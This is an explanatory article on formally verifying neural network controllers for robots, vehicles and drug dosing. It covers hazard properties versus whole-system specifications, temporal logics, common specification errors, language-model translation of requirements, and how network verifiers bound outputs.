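# Verifying learned controllers against specific hazards or general specifications

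## What is verified, and how broad the claim can be

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a program that engineers train, rather than write by hand, to steer a machine. It takes in sensor readings and outputs the machine's next action. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation with adjustable numbers. A training algorithm tunes these numbers until the machine does well in practice runs. Researchers have built learned controllers for robots, cars, aircraft warning systems and antibiotic dosing. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written requirement in every situation the requirement covers.

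Someone has to write the requirement that a controller is verified against, and it can be narrow or broad. "Do not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead" is a hazard property, which forbids one dangerous response in a stated set of situations. Proving it is targeted verification. "Never collide, and reach the goal" is a general specification, which constrains the behaviour of the whole system. A general specification is closer to what a robot's owner wants, but a hazard property is usually much easier to prove.

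### One robot and its loop

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to steer a Turtlebot 3, a cheap wheeled robot common in research labs, across an arena to a target without a map. Seven lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser beams, point ahead and to the sides at 30-degree intervals and have a range of one metre. The network's nine inputs are the seven sensor readings and the target's direction and distance. Two layers of 16 units process these, and the network outputs one of three actions: go forward, turn left or turn right. Each turn rotates the robot 30 degrees on the spot.

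Then the cycle starts again with new readings, which depend partly on the last action. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before the turn, so six of the seven readings shift by one place and one is new. The controller and machine together form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next input. The machine's dynamics are the rules for how it responds to an action, such as how far it rolls and how fast it stops.

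An engineer can verify the network alone, as a function from nine numbers to one action. Verifying where the robot will be after ten actions also requires a model of the dynamics and some account of what the sensors will read at each new position.

### What a proof adds to testing

Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 networks that had a success rate of at least 96% in training. They then used a verifier, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, to check each network for readings where an obstacle stands straight ahead or slightly to one side, another direction is free, and the network still outputs "forward". The verifier found such readings for 752 of the 780 networks.

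This is somewhat alarming, because the bad readings exist and the group confirmed on a physical robot that the flaws were real. But the result does not show how often a robot would encounter such readings, and a network that succeeds 96% of the time evidently does not encounter them constantly.

Better testing would have found some of the same faults. Gradient attacks, which follow the slope of the network's output towards bad behaviour, found 1,421 collision violations, while the verifier found 2,126. If the aim is only to estimate the size of the bad region, random sampling works very well. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) compared sampling with verification on partly trained navigation networks. Using 100 samples, it estimated that the networks broke the properties on 76.0% of the relevant inputs, compared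 with the verifier's figure of 76.5%. Sampling took about a twentieth of a second, and the verifier took more than two and a half minutes.

Sampling cannot show that the bad region is empty. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, argue that safety requires showing this, since a disturbance with a probability of only 5% may still occur during a long drive. Their own guarantee, however, holds only while the equations that describe the vehicle are accurate. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, puts a similar condition on the guarantees of formal methods in general, which hold only if the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumed dynamics all match the real task.

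A query to a verifier has a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the network's output must satisfy for every input in that set. "Proved" means that no input in the set violates the postcondition. "Counterexample found" means that the verifier has produced a specific input that does, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Undecided" means that the verifier ran out of time or memory, or that its approximations were too coarse to give an answer.

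In the yearly competition for these tools, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided query earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The penalty makes sense because a proof is useful only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Counterexamples can also be unreliable in borderline cases, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while networks run in rounded arithmetic. The organisers therefore do not let a counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 overturn another tool's proof.

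A closed-loop verifier typically computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get to from its starting states. The exact set is too hard to find, so the verifier computes one that is slightly too large. If this enlarged set contains no collisions, the robot won't collide. If it contains one, the true set may or may not, and the result is "undecided", which is easy to misread as a failed test. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that a controller nobody can certify is not necessarily unsafe.

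### Four scales

A verification claim can be more targeted or more general on four separate scales: how much behaviour the requirement forbids, how many inputs or starting situations it covers, how long the guarantee lasts, and how much of the system the proof includes. Three claims from the literature show that a result can be general on one scale and targeted on another.

Marchesini and colleagues wrote a safety property for a Turtlebot whose controller takes eleven lidar readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and two inputs for the target's position. If the front reading is between 0 and 0.05, the action must not be "forward", whatever the other inputs are. They set the 0.05 limit by measuring how much room the robot needs to turn away at full speed.

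*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise-control benchmark in which one car follows another that suddenly slows down. The network sets the follower's acceleration ten times a second. For five seconds, the gap must not fall below 10 metres plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the starting speed. The requirement therefore covers fifty decisions in a row, each of which changes the inputs to the next.

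In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) studied a system that helps aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending. They proved that it stays safe indefinitely in some encounter scenarios, and mapped the regions of counterexamples in the unsafe ones.

| Scale | Close obstacle (Marchesini and colleagues) | Following distance (Sasaki and colleagues) | Aircraft encounter (Teuber and colleagues) |
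|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour forbidden | One action | Any run of accelerations that closes the gap too far | Any run of advisories that ends in a collision |
| Inputs covered | Every input with a close obstacle in front | A small box of starting states, one traffic scenario | The scenarios where the proof went through |
| Duration | One step | Five seconds | Unlimited |
| System included | Network | Network and dynamics | Network and dynamics |

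The row on inputs shows why the claims can't be ranked simply by breadth. The obstacle property is the narrowest claim on the other three scales, but it leaves twelve of the thirteen inputs free and so covers a twentieth of the entire input space. The cruise-control claim starts from a box in which each car's speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. The proof does not show whether the same controller still works when its car starts one metre per second faster.

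Some work falls in between. Amir and colleagues checked sequences of up to twelve actions without a full model of the arena. They relied on the fact that a turn only shifts the lidar readings along.

None of the three claims in the table includes the sensors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) formally defines a closed loop in a fairly typical way, by its initial states, dynamics, disturbances, time horizon, goal and unsafe states, and its network receives the true state directly. Sensing can be added to the model. For a small racing car in a sequence of hallways, *Case Study* (2019) models the length of each lidar beam from the car's position and the surrounding walls, but the work of verification then grows exponentially with the number of beams. The model also requires the positions of the walls, which a robot without a map doesn't have.

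The literature has no standard terms for the contrast between narrow and broad claims. Marchesini and colleagues call their narrow requirements "task-level properties", a term that suggests broad ones to an outsider. Sasaki and colleagues separate open-loop specifications of a network from closed-loop behaviour, a division by how much of the system the proof includes. Kresse and colleagues, who study repair, contrast "local" methods with "trajectory-level" ones, which is closer to a division by time. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses the phrase "system-level safety specifications", and its proof covers the network, dynamics and lidar together. These divisions differ, so two papers that both claim a general guarantee may be broad in quite different respects.

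### What one proof implies about another

If every behaviour that satisfies a general specification also satisfies a hazard property, then a proof of the specification also proves the property. But failing to prove the specification does not disprove the property. For example, an engineer who fails to prove "never collide" may still be able to prove "do not drive forward into a close obstacle". If the verifier finds a collision, the robot may have reached it in a way that the hazard property does not cover. If the verifier is undecided, both requirements remain open.

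A closed-loop claim covers only the states that the system can reach from its stated starting points, while a property of the network alone covers every input in the precondition, reachable or not. A robot could be provably free of collisions in one corridor and still output "forward" on close-obstacle readings that never occur there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), on a surgical robot, shows the states in which the controller can violate a property alongside the states it passes through in 1,000 ordinary runs.

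Broader claims are harder to prove, so the broadest one is not always worth attempting. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find that methods which support richer requirements typically handle smaller problems and need stronger assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. The Turtlebot queries about a single step usually finished within seconds, while those about twelve steps usually ran for hours. Of all 4,680 queries, 9.6% hit the twelve-hour limit, all of them about twelve steps.

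So engineers often try to build the general claim out of smaller ones. A set of proved hazard properties implies the general claim only if it covers every way to fail. There is a decent argument that the Turtlebot's properties do. The robot turns on the spot, so only the "forward" action can cause a collision, and the obstacle must then be straight ahead or slightly to the left or right. Amir and colleagues wrote one property for each case. The argument assumes that obstacles stand still and that the sensor beams miss nothing important in the gaps between them. It also leaves out cases where the robot has no free direction, which the preconditions exclude.

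A rule that only governs the last moment before a collision fails when the system has momentum. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that is already moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. The car has not hit anything yet, but no available action can prevent the collision.

Lists of properties tend to miss some unsafe states unless there is an argument that they cover them all. Each time their robot entered an unsafe state during training, Marchesini and colleagues counted how many of their hand-written properties applied. The average was below one, so some unsafe states had no applicable property. In the surgical experiments, controllers trained on part of a list never violated those properties but violated the others far more often.

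Coverage can also be a theorem. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, built a network that sets doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its concentration in the blood gets too high. Their general claim is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives. The network verifier checks something much smaller, a property of one dose:

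c + K · f(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c ≤ C_safe

Here c is the current concentration, f(c) is the dose the network outputs, and K is a constant that converts a dose into the peak concentration it would cause by itself. K depends on the patient's blood volume and on how fast the body absorbs and clears the drug.

The rest of the proof is by induction. Earlier doses have passed their peak and can only decline, so the total stays below c plus the new peak, and therefore below the limit. The patient is still within the limit when the next dose is due, so the same step applies again. Sirman and colleagues carried out this argument in Rocq, a program that checks proofs line by line. The argument requires doses to be far enough apart for the previous one to peak, and it treats the body as a single compartment, which is a simplification. Under these two conditions, a one-step property of the network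 is enough to guarantee that the total stays below the limit indefinitely.

### Safety, completion and what to measure

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, give the standard distinction from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a mobile robot reaching its goal. Hazard properties of the "do not" kind are safety properties, so a controller can satisfy a long list of them by doing nothing useful, such as keeping the robot parked so that it never drives into anything.

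Amir and colleagues guarded against this by also searching for loops in which the robot turns forever without moving forward. Of the 780 networks, 2 passed the checks for three kinds of collision and three kinds of loop. One of the two was much more cautious, moving forward only if an obstacle ahead was twice as far away as the other network required.

Any comparison of narrow and broad verification therefore has to track violations, task completion and the ability to certify as separate outcomes. Two measures of violations are easy to confuse. The collision rate is the share of test runs that end in a collision. The formal violation rate is the share of a property's input region, by volume, on which the controller breaks the property. Marchesini and colleagues read a lower formal rate as fewer collisions, but whether that holds depends on where in the region the robot spends its time. Averaging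 over several properties loses more information. The surgical study reports mean rates of 3.07% for a controller trained with a collision penalty and 27% for one trained without, and warns that some violations do far more damage than others.

Task completion, or the success rate, needs its own column because safety results don't measure it. Two of the controllers that Marchesini and colleagues trained had almost the same average collision cost in an unfamiliar test arena (17.9 and 18.2), but one reached an average of 7.7 goals and the other 2.5.

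Even a controller that behaves perfectly can have a small certified region, the part of the input space on which a verifier has shown that the property holds. This can happen when the network is so large that the verifier keeps returning "undecided". *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) addresses this problem by having a small module make all the safety-critical decisions, which is meant to let existing verifiers certify large portions of the module's inputs. In the indoor navigation task, the module takes a scan of eleven lidar beams as input and has five obstacle properties to satisfy. A separate set of experiments measures whether the robot still completes its task.

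## Turning hazards and requirements into formal properties

A verifier works on numbers, such as a network's inputs and outputs or the variables in a model of the machine, but the people who commission a robot usually start from an accident they want to prevent. Safety engineers have a procedure for getting from the accident to the numbers, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it, STPA works backward from losses to safety constraints. It takes a lot of expert labour, so engineers mainly use it in fields like aviation, where a failure can kill people.

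### From a loss to a forbidden action

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to a learned controller for a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They first listed four losses: injury to a person, damage to property, damage to the drone and mission failure. They then named the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment and that the system never needs to be in, so "close to the ground" would be a bad choice for a drone that has to land. One of their hazards was that the drone gets too close to an obstacle, and the operating requirements set the minimum separation at 0.25 metres.

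Next, the analyst looks for control actions that could lead to the hazard. An action can be too strong, too weak, too early, too late, missing, or taken in the wrong context. An action in the wrong context becomes a hazard property with the context as the precondition and the action as the forbidden output. A missing action can be expressed in the same form, with a postcondition that requires an action such as braking. Timing is harder to express because a rule about delay needs a sequence of decisions, and a query about a single decision can't capture it.

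A verifier still cannot check the 0.25-metre distance on a network, because it describes where the drone is and the network receives sensor readings. Someone has to decide which readings signal the hazard and set the threshold well above 0.25 metres, because the requirements let the drone fly at up to 15 metres per second, fast enough to cover 0.25 metres in a sixtieth of a second.

### One lidar property, interval by interval

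The Turtlebot property of Marchesini and colleagues shows what the result looks like. In full, it is:

x₀, …, x₄ ∈ [0, 1] and x₅ ∈ [0, 0.05] and x₆, …, x₁₀ ∈ [0, 1] and x₁₁, x₁₂ ∈ [−1, 1] ⇒ a ≠ 4

The inputs x₀ to x₁₀ are the eleven lidar readings, with x₅ pointing straight ahead, and x₁₁ and x₁₂ are the distance and direction to the goal. The chosen action is a, and action 4 is "forward".

The upper limit on x₅ matters most. Suppose an engineer widens the interval to [0, 0.2]. A proof of the wider property also proves the original, because the new precondition contains the old one. But under the wider property the robot isn't allowed to approach anything closely, so a good network that drives up to a goal beside a wall will fail. If the engineer narrows the interval to [0, 0.02], more networks pass, including some that drive forward at a reading of 0.03, where a robot at full speed no longer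 has room to turn. Setting the limit for full speed seems right because the network doesn't receive the robot's speed as an input, so the property can't make exceptions for a slow robot.

The other ten beams can take any value in their range. This makes the claim strong, but it also allows combinations of readings that no real room would produce, and the verifier may return one of these as a counterexample. Requiring the side beams to show free space would exclude some of these combinations, but it would also exclude real dead ends. Amir and colleagues made roughly this choice when they required that another direction be free.

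The goal inputs also cover their full range, so the property includes the case where the goal is directly behind the obstacle. A network trained to reach goals is probably most likely to drive forward in that case. A precondition limited to goals at the side would exclude it.

Only x₅ has a tight limit, so the property does not apply when an obstacle slightly off centre shortens x₄ or x₆ but not x₅. The robot is wider than a beam, so further properties are needed to cover its corners.

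The postcondition is easy to get wrong. The network scores each action and the robot takes the one with the highest score, so "not forward" means that at least one other action outscores "forward". Marchesini and colleagues print a stricter general formula, which requires "forward" to score below every other action. If forward scores 1.5, left 1 and right 2, the robot safely turns right, but the printed condition fails. Their procedure for counting violations uses the correct, weaker condition.

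### Specifications for the whole system

General specifications describe where the closed loop may go, so they refer to states of the system, such as positions and speeds. The simplest kind names an unsafe set U and requires the state s(t) to stay out of it for ever:

s(t) ∉ U for every t ≥ 0

Choosing U takes some care. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof for a network that docks one spacecraft with another in two dimensions. Docking requires contact, so a "never touch" rule would forbid the task. The paper therefore defines a crash as docking above a safe speed, so U depends on both position and speed.

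A reach-avoid specification adds a goal set G and a time limit T:

for some t ≤ T, s(t) ∈ G, and s(τ) ∉ U for every τ ≤ t

This formula requires the system to reach the goal by time T and to stay out of the unsafe set U until it does. It allows a robot to reach its goal and then roll into a wall. A stricter version requires the system to avoid U for the whole period up to T.

Longer tasks need a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒). The main ones are □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building:

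□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

The formula means that the robot keeps returning to office 1 and office 2, is never in the conference room when it is busy, and visits the break room at some point. The symbols □◇ mean "again and again, without end". The conference-room part needs brackets, as in □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C), but the survey prints it as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C. By the usual order of operations, the version without brackets only means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start, so the robot may still enter later while the room is busy.

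LTL has no seconds or metres. Signal temporal logic (STL) has both, because its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold and its operators carry time intervals. This example comes from Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*:

□[0,30] (speed > 100 ⇒ □[0,40] (rpm > 4000))

The formula means that whenever the vehicle's speed is above 100 during the first 30 seconds, the engine speed stays above 4,000 for the next 40 seconds.

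STL can also measure how well a run satisfies a formula, using a number called robustness. For "always stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles", robustness is the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run, in metres, minus 0.25. A run that gets no closer than 0.4 metres scores 0.15, and one that gets as close as 0.2 metres scores −0.05. Yes-or-no properties lose this information, and *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) criticises them for treating a marginally unsafe action like a severely dangerous one.

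Local robustness, despite the name, is a different thing. It is a property of the network alone, and it requires that small errors in the input do not change the action. For a chosen input x⁰ and an error bound ε:

|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ⇒ the network picks the same action for x as for x⁰

Local robustness is useful when nobody can say in advance which action is right, as with camera images. But it does not make the action safe, since a network can be highly robust around an input and still drive straight at a wall. It also cannot hold around every input, because the action has to change somewhere between "wall far away" and "wall close".

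The bound ε also covers only small errors. Senczyszyn and colleagues tested drones with random sensor noise, readings up to five frames old, and up to half of the field of view blocked, and no small ε covers a blocked view. The physical robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* had a similar problem because its software replaced any missing lidar return with the maximum reading of 3 metres. If a nearby shiny object returns no valid signal, the network receives the reading for open space, so no obstacle property applies.

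Widening the precondition of a hazard property is a simple way to allow for limited sensor error. If the front reading can be 0.02 too long, an obstacle at a true distance of 0.05 may appear at 0.07, so the interval for x₅ must extend to 0.07.

### What richer specifications cost

In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues sort methods for verifying the closed loop by the specifications each method supports. Their scalability ratings are rough judgements, because they did not run a common benchmark.

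| Method | Specifications supported | Typical assumptions | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction, which replaces the continuous world with a finite set of states | All of LTL and somewhat more | The finite model is faithful to the world | Poor |
| Reachability analysis, which computes the reachable set | Mainly reach-avoid | Usually an accurate model of the dynamics | Moderate |
| Certificate functions, whose values show that the system stays safe or settles down | Staying in a safe set, or converging to a target | Often no explicit model | Good |

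The number of states in a discrete abstraction grows rapidly as the system gets more complex, and according to the survey, assuming a faithful finite model is unrealistic in most cases. Most reachability methods that track sets of states have succeeded only on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Certificate functions scale best, but engineers usually train them on a finite set of runs. A trained certificate proves nothing until its conditions have been checked over the whole state space, which usually reintroduces the need for a model.

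The rows also overlap somewhat. One method in the survey builds a network that maps a run's starting state to its STL robustness, then uses ordinary network verification to look for starting states with negative robustness. This allows methods in the middle row to handle STL formulas.

A richer specification doesn't necessarily bring a stronger guarantee. Certificate functions support only the simplest specifications in the table, but they can prove safety for unlimited time, which many reachability proofs don't cover. An engineer who only needs "never enter U" gains nothing from a method that can also handle specifications about office rounds and break rooms. One-step hazard properties such as the lidar rule are outside the table because they don't describe the behavior of the closed loop.

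### How specifications go wrong

The most serious fault in a specification is a missing hazard, because a verifier checks only the rules it is given. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* lists ten rules meant to keep a four-legged robot inside a square area 16 metres wide. Within 2 metres of an edge, the robot must not walk forward if it faces the edge, or backward if it faces away. It counts as facing the edge only if its heading is within 45 degrees of straight towards it. A robot halfway along the left edge with a heading 50 degrees off could therefore walk forward, approaching the edge at 64% of its speed, without breaking any of the ten rules. A proof of all ten would still succeed, and the gap would show up only in test runs, when the robot left the area without breaking a rule. In the published simulations the shielded robot had no violations, so the gap may rarely matter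 in practice.

Rules can also conflict. In the same paper's indoor navigation task, the robot can only turn left, turn right or go forward. One obstacle rule forbids turning left or going forward when lidar beams 4 and 5 both read at most 0.2 metres. Another forbids turning right or going forward when beams 7 and 8 both read at most 0.2 metres. A robot facing a flat wall from 16 centimetres away triggers both rules and has no permitted action. The verifier will find counterexamples for every possible network, so more training won't help.

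This conflict is easy to overlook because it barely changes the certified share. Each beam reads up to 3 metres, so the region where all four readings are short fills only about one fifty-thousandth of the space of readings. An engineer can find such conflicts before training by searching for readings at which the rules together forbid every action.

A requirement can also be satisfied vacuously, meaning that the situation it covers never arises. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is true of any system that never receives a request. A hazard property of a network is vacuous if its precondition never occurs in operation, for example because someone wrote the threshold in metres when the inputs run from 0 to 1. The proof is then valid but gives no protection against the hazard. Logging how often each precondition holds during ordinary runs will reveal this fault.

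Some formulas are true of every system. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people to formalise the requirement that, at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One person with a background in formal logic wrote:

◇[0,30] (v > 100 ⇒ □[0,20] (v > 100))

If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication is true. Otherwise, the speed stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the implication is true at the start. So a parked car satisfies the formula. Replacing "implies" with "and" fixes the formula.

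Such mistakes are common. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 87 formulas that engineers and academics had produced with a graphical tool. Five were always true or impossible to satisfy, nine had a redundant part, and five had a part with no effect on the result. The other 68 passed, but they may still not have expressed what the tool's users intended.

A temporal formula, like a list of hazard properties, may allow the robot to do nothing useful. For example, Manganaris and colleagues mention the rule "always periodically return to the charging station", which a robot can satisfy by never leaving the charger.

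Finally, some requirements cannot be written as formulas over the available sensor readings. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* gives the example that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table. Its safety rules refer only to lidar distances or to the robot's position and heading, which cannot be used to define a glass. An engineer could add an input from an image classifier that detects glasses near edges. The property would then be easy to write, but the proof would depend on the classifier being right.

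People often miss these faults when they read a specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification. Participants judged whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid" and usually missed specifications that allowed a losing plan. Experience with formal methods helped a little. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference, and people were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

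### Specifications from data and language models

Specification mining tries to extract formulas from recorded behaviour so that people don't have to write them by hand. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) searches separately for a goal the system eventually reaches (◇ψ) and an invariant that always holds (□φ). It tries temporal formulas up to a fixed size, then combines them with "and", "or" and "not". For invariants it allows only these connectives and "next", which keeps the search smaller and prevents goals from being hidden inside invariants.

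Manganaris and colleagues consider mining from the full STL grammar intractable for now because there are too many candidate formulas and recordings give too little guidance. They also point out that most methods learn unconditional formulas from complete recordings. Hazard properties are conditional, so these methods largely can't learn them. More fundamentally, a recording shows what the system did, which is not always what it must do. If a robot never went near the stairs, its records can't show whether it was following a rule or stayed away by chance, and a hazard that never occurred won't appear in the records.

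Adding a new property each time a robot gets into an unsafe situation during training partly solves the problem of writing properties by hand. Marchesini and colleagues relied entirely on this method for a simulated drone because its properties were too hard to write manually.

Language models start from the written requirement instead. Translating these requirements is hard because they contain informal expressions of time, physical units, arithmetic and triggering events, as *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) tested seven models on 500 expert-written requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The strongest models translated about 89% into correct STL at the first attempt. In a typical error, a small model turned "the blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes" into a formula with "eventually", which the blind would satisfy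 by being closed for a single instant. In another case, the model read 15 minutes as 15 seconds and left out three of the four constraints.

Ye and Yin then had each formula translated back into English, so that the user could accept it or explain what was wrong. After up to ten rounds of this feedback, the four best models reached 98.0% to 99.2%. When the models were told only that a formula was wrong, without an explanation, the strongest one stayed at about 90%.

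Another language model played the user in these experiments. Experts later checked 634 accepted formulas and found five wrong. In a smaller trial, real users accepted a formula in 92.5% to 100% of sessions with the four best models. Acceptance is weaker evidence than a check for correctness, since Siu's participants readily approved bad specifications.

The two studies also tested different things. Ye and Yin's users checked whether a formula matched what they meant. Siu and colleagues asked whether the specification was good enough to guarantee the outcome, and plain English did not help with that. Translating the formulas back into English would probably have caught the missing brackets in the office robot's formula, but it would not have caught the gap in the four-legged robot's ten rules, because they are accurate translations of an incomplete list.

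## Checking a neural network against named hazards

A hazard property covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't run the network on all of them. Instead, it calculates bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in a box, where each input variable has its own interval.

The verifier starts by negating the property. To check "when the front reading is at most 0.05, do not go forward", it looks for an input with a front reading of at most 0.05 on which "forward" gets the highest score. If the limits on the outputs rule out such an input, the verifier has a proof. If it tries an input from the box and "forward" gets the highest score, it has a counterexample. If neither happens, the limits are too loose, so it splits the box into smaller boxes and repeats the process on each. It stops when it has proved the property for every box, found a counterexample or run out of time.

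### A small network by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Take an invented controller with two inputs, the distance x to an obstacle ahead and the distance z to the goal, both scaled from 0 to 1. It has two ReLU units, and F is its score for "forward":

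h₁ = ReLU(z + x)

h₂ = ReLU(z − x)

F = h₁ − h₂

The score for "turn" is always 1. When the goal is further away than the obstacle, F equals 2x, so the robot sensibly goes forward if x is above 0.5 and otherwise turns. The hazard property is that the robot must not go forward when x is at most 0.2. The verifier therefore looks for an x between 0 and 0.2 and a z between 0 and 1 that make F at least 1.

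Interval arithmetic computes each quantity's range from the ranges of its inputs. The sum z + x lies between 0 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference z − x lies between −0.2 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. F is largest when h₁ is large and h₂ is small, which gives an upper bound of 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. This is above 1, so the result is still inconclusive.

In fact F never exceeds 0.4 in this box. The limit is loose because it uses z = 1 for h₁ and z = 0 for h₂, and no single input has both. Splitting the box at z = 0.5 makes this kind of mismatch smaller:

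| Range of z | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Upper limit on F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1 | 1.2 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.7 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.9 | Proved |

F is below 1 on both halves, so the property holds. If the score for "turn" were 0.3 instead of 1, splitting could not prove the property, because the input x = 0.2, z = 1 is a counterexample. It gives F = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which exceeds 0.3.

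On real networks, the limits can start out much looser than this. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) measured one network whose output varied by about 0.009 over its full input box. Neurify, a verifier with tighter bounds than plain intervals, calculated a range of 11. Splitting the box eventually tightens the range, but halving each of nine inputs once makes 512 boxes.

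### Better bounds, and why the problem stays hard

A verifier can also keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the small network z + x is never negative, so h₁ is exactly z + x. And h₂ is never less than z − x. Putting these together gives

F ≤ (z + x) − (z − x) = 2x ≤ 0.4

which proves the property without any split. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how their tool does this for whole networks by replacing every curved or bent function with straight lines that stay above and below it. The choice of line matters. Any slope a between 0 and 1 gives a true statement h₂ ≥ a(z − x), but a = 0 brings the limit on F back to 1.2. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to an automatic search for good slopes.

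Another approach splits on the ReLU units instead of the inputs. Either z is at least x and h₂ equals z − x, or z is smaller and h₂ is zero. In each case the whole network is linear, so standard methods can find its exact maximum. This always gives a definite answer eventually, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The Turtlebot networks of Amir and colleagues have 32 units, which allows about 4 billion combinations for one decision. A query about twelve decisions in a row contains 384 units.

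This growth is probably unavoidable in some cases, because the problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a large family of other problems quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for those. A standard member of the family is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". ReLU units can encode these clauses. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the values break that clause and 0 when they satisfy it. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes values in between. Some input makes all these expressions zero exactly when the clauses have a solution.

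Ladner and colleagues report that the yearly competition uses 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can use the networks to find bugs in verifiers. NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so trained controllers can be much easier to verify.

### Solvers and the networks they can handle

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, treats a network as a set of linear equations plus a rule for each ReLU unit. It solves the equations with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Its successor, Marabou, adds bound calculations and better rules for choosing splits. With enough time and memory, such a solver always gives a definite answer.

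Alpha-beta-CROWN relies on fast bounds and a very large number of splits. It runs on graphics processors, which can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues, who develop alpha-beta-CROWN, argue that exact solvers scale poorly because they make little use of this hardware. Competition results give their claim some support. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first of seven tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and first of thirteen in 2026. Marabou entered neither year, so the results don't compare the two tools directly. The two approaches also overlap somewhat, since alpha-beta-CROWN uses an exact solver on some smaller networks.

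Vibecheck placed second in 2026, ahead of several tools that had been in development for years. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, is designed to catch tools that report false proofs by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. But a good placing doesn't guarantee sound proofs. SobolBox, which placed twelfth, bases its "proved" answers on sampling, and its developer describes them as unsound.

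The largest network in both years was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its size is only a limited guide to checking controllers, because the range of inputs a query covers also matters. Image queries usually start from one picture and allow small changes to its pixels. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robot vision, the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the queries cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The networks that come with queries about every state of a machine have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

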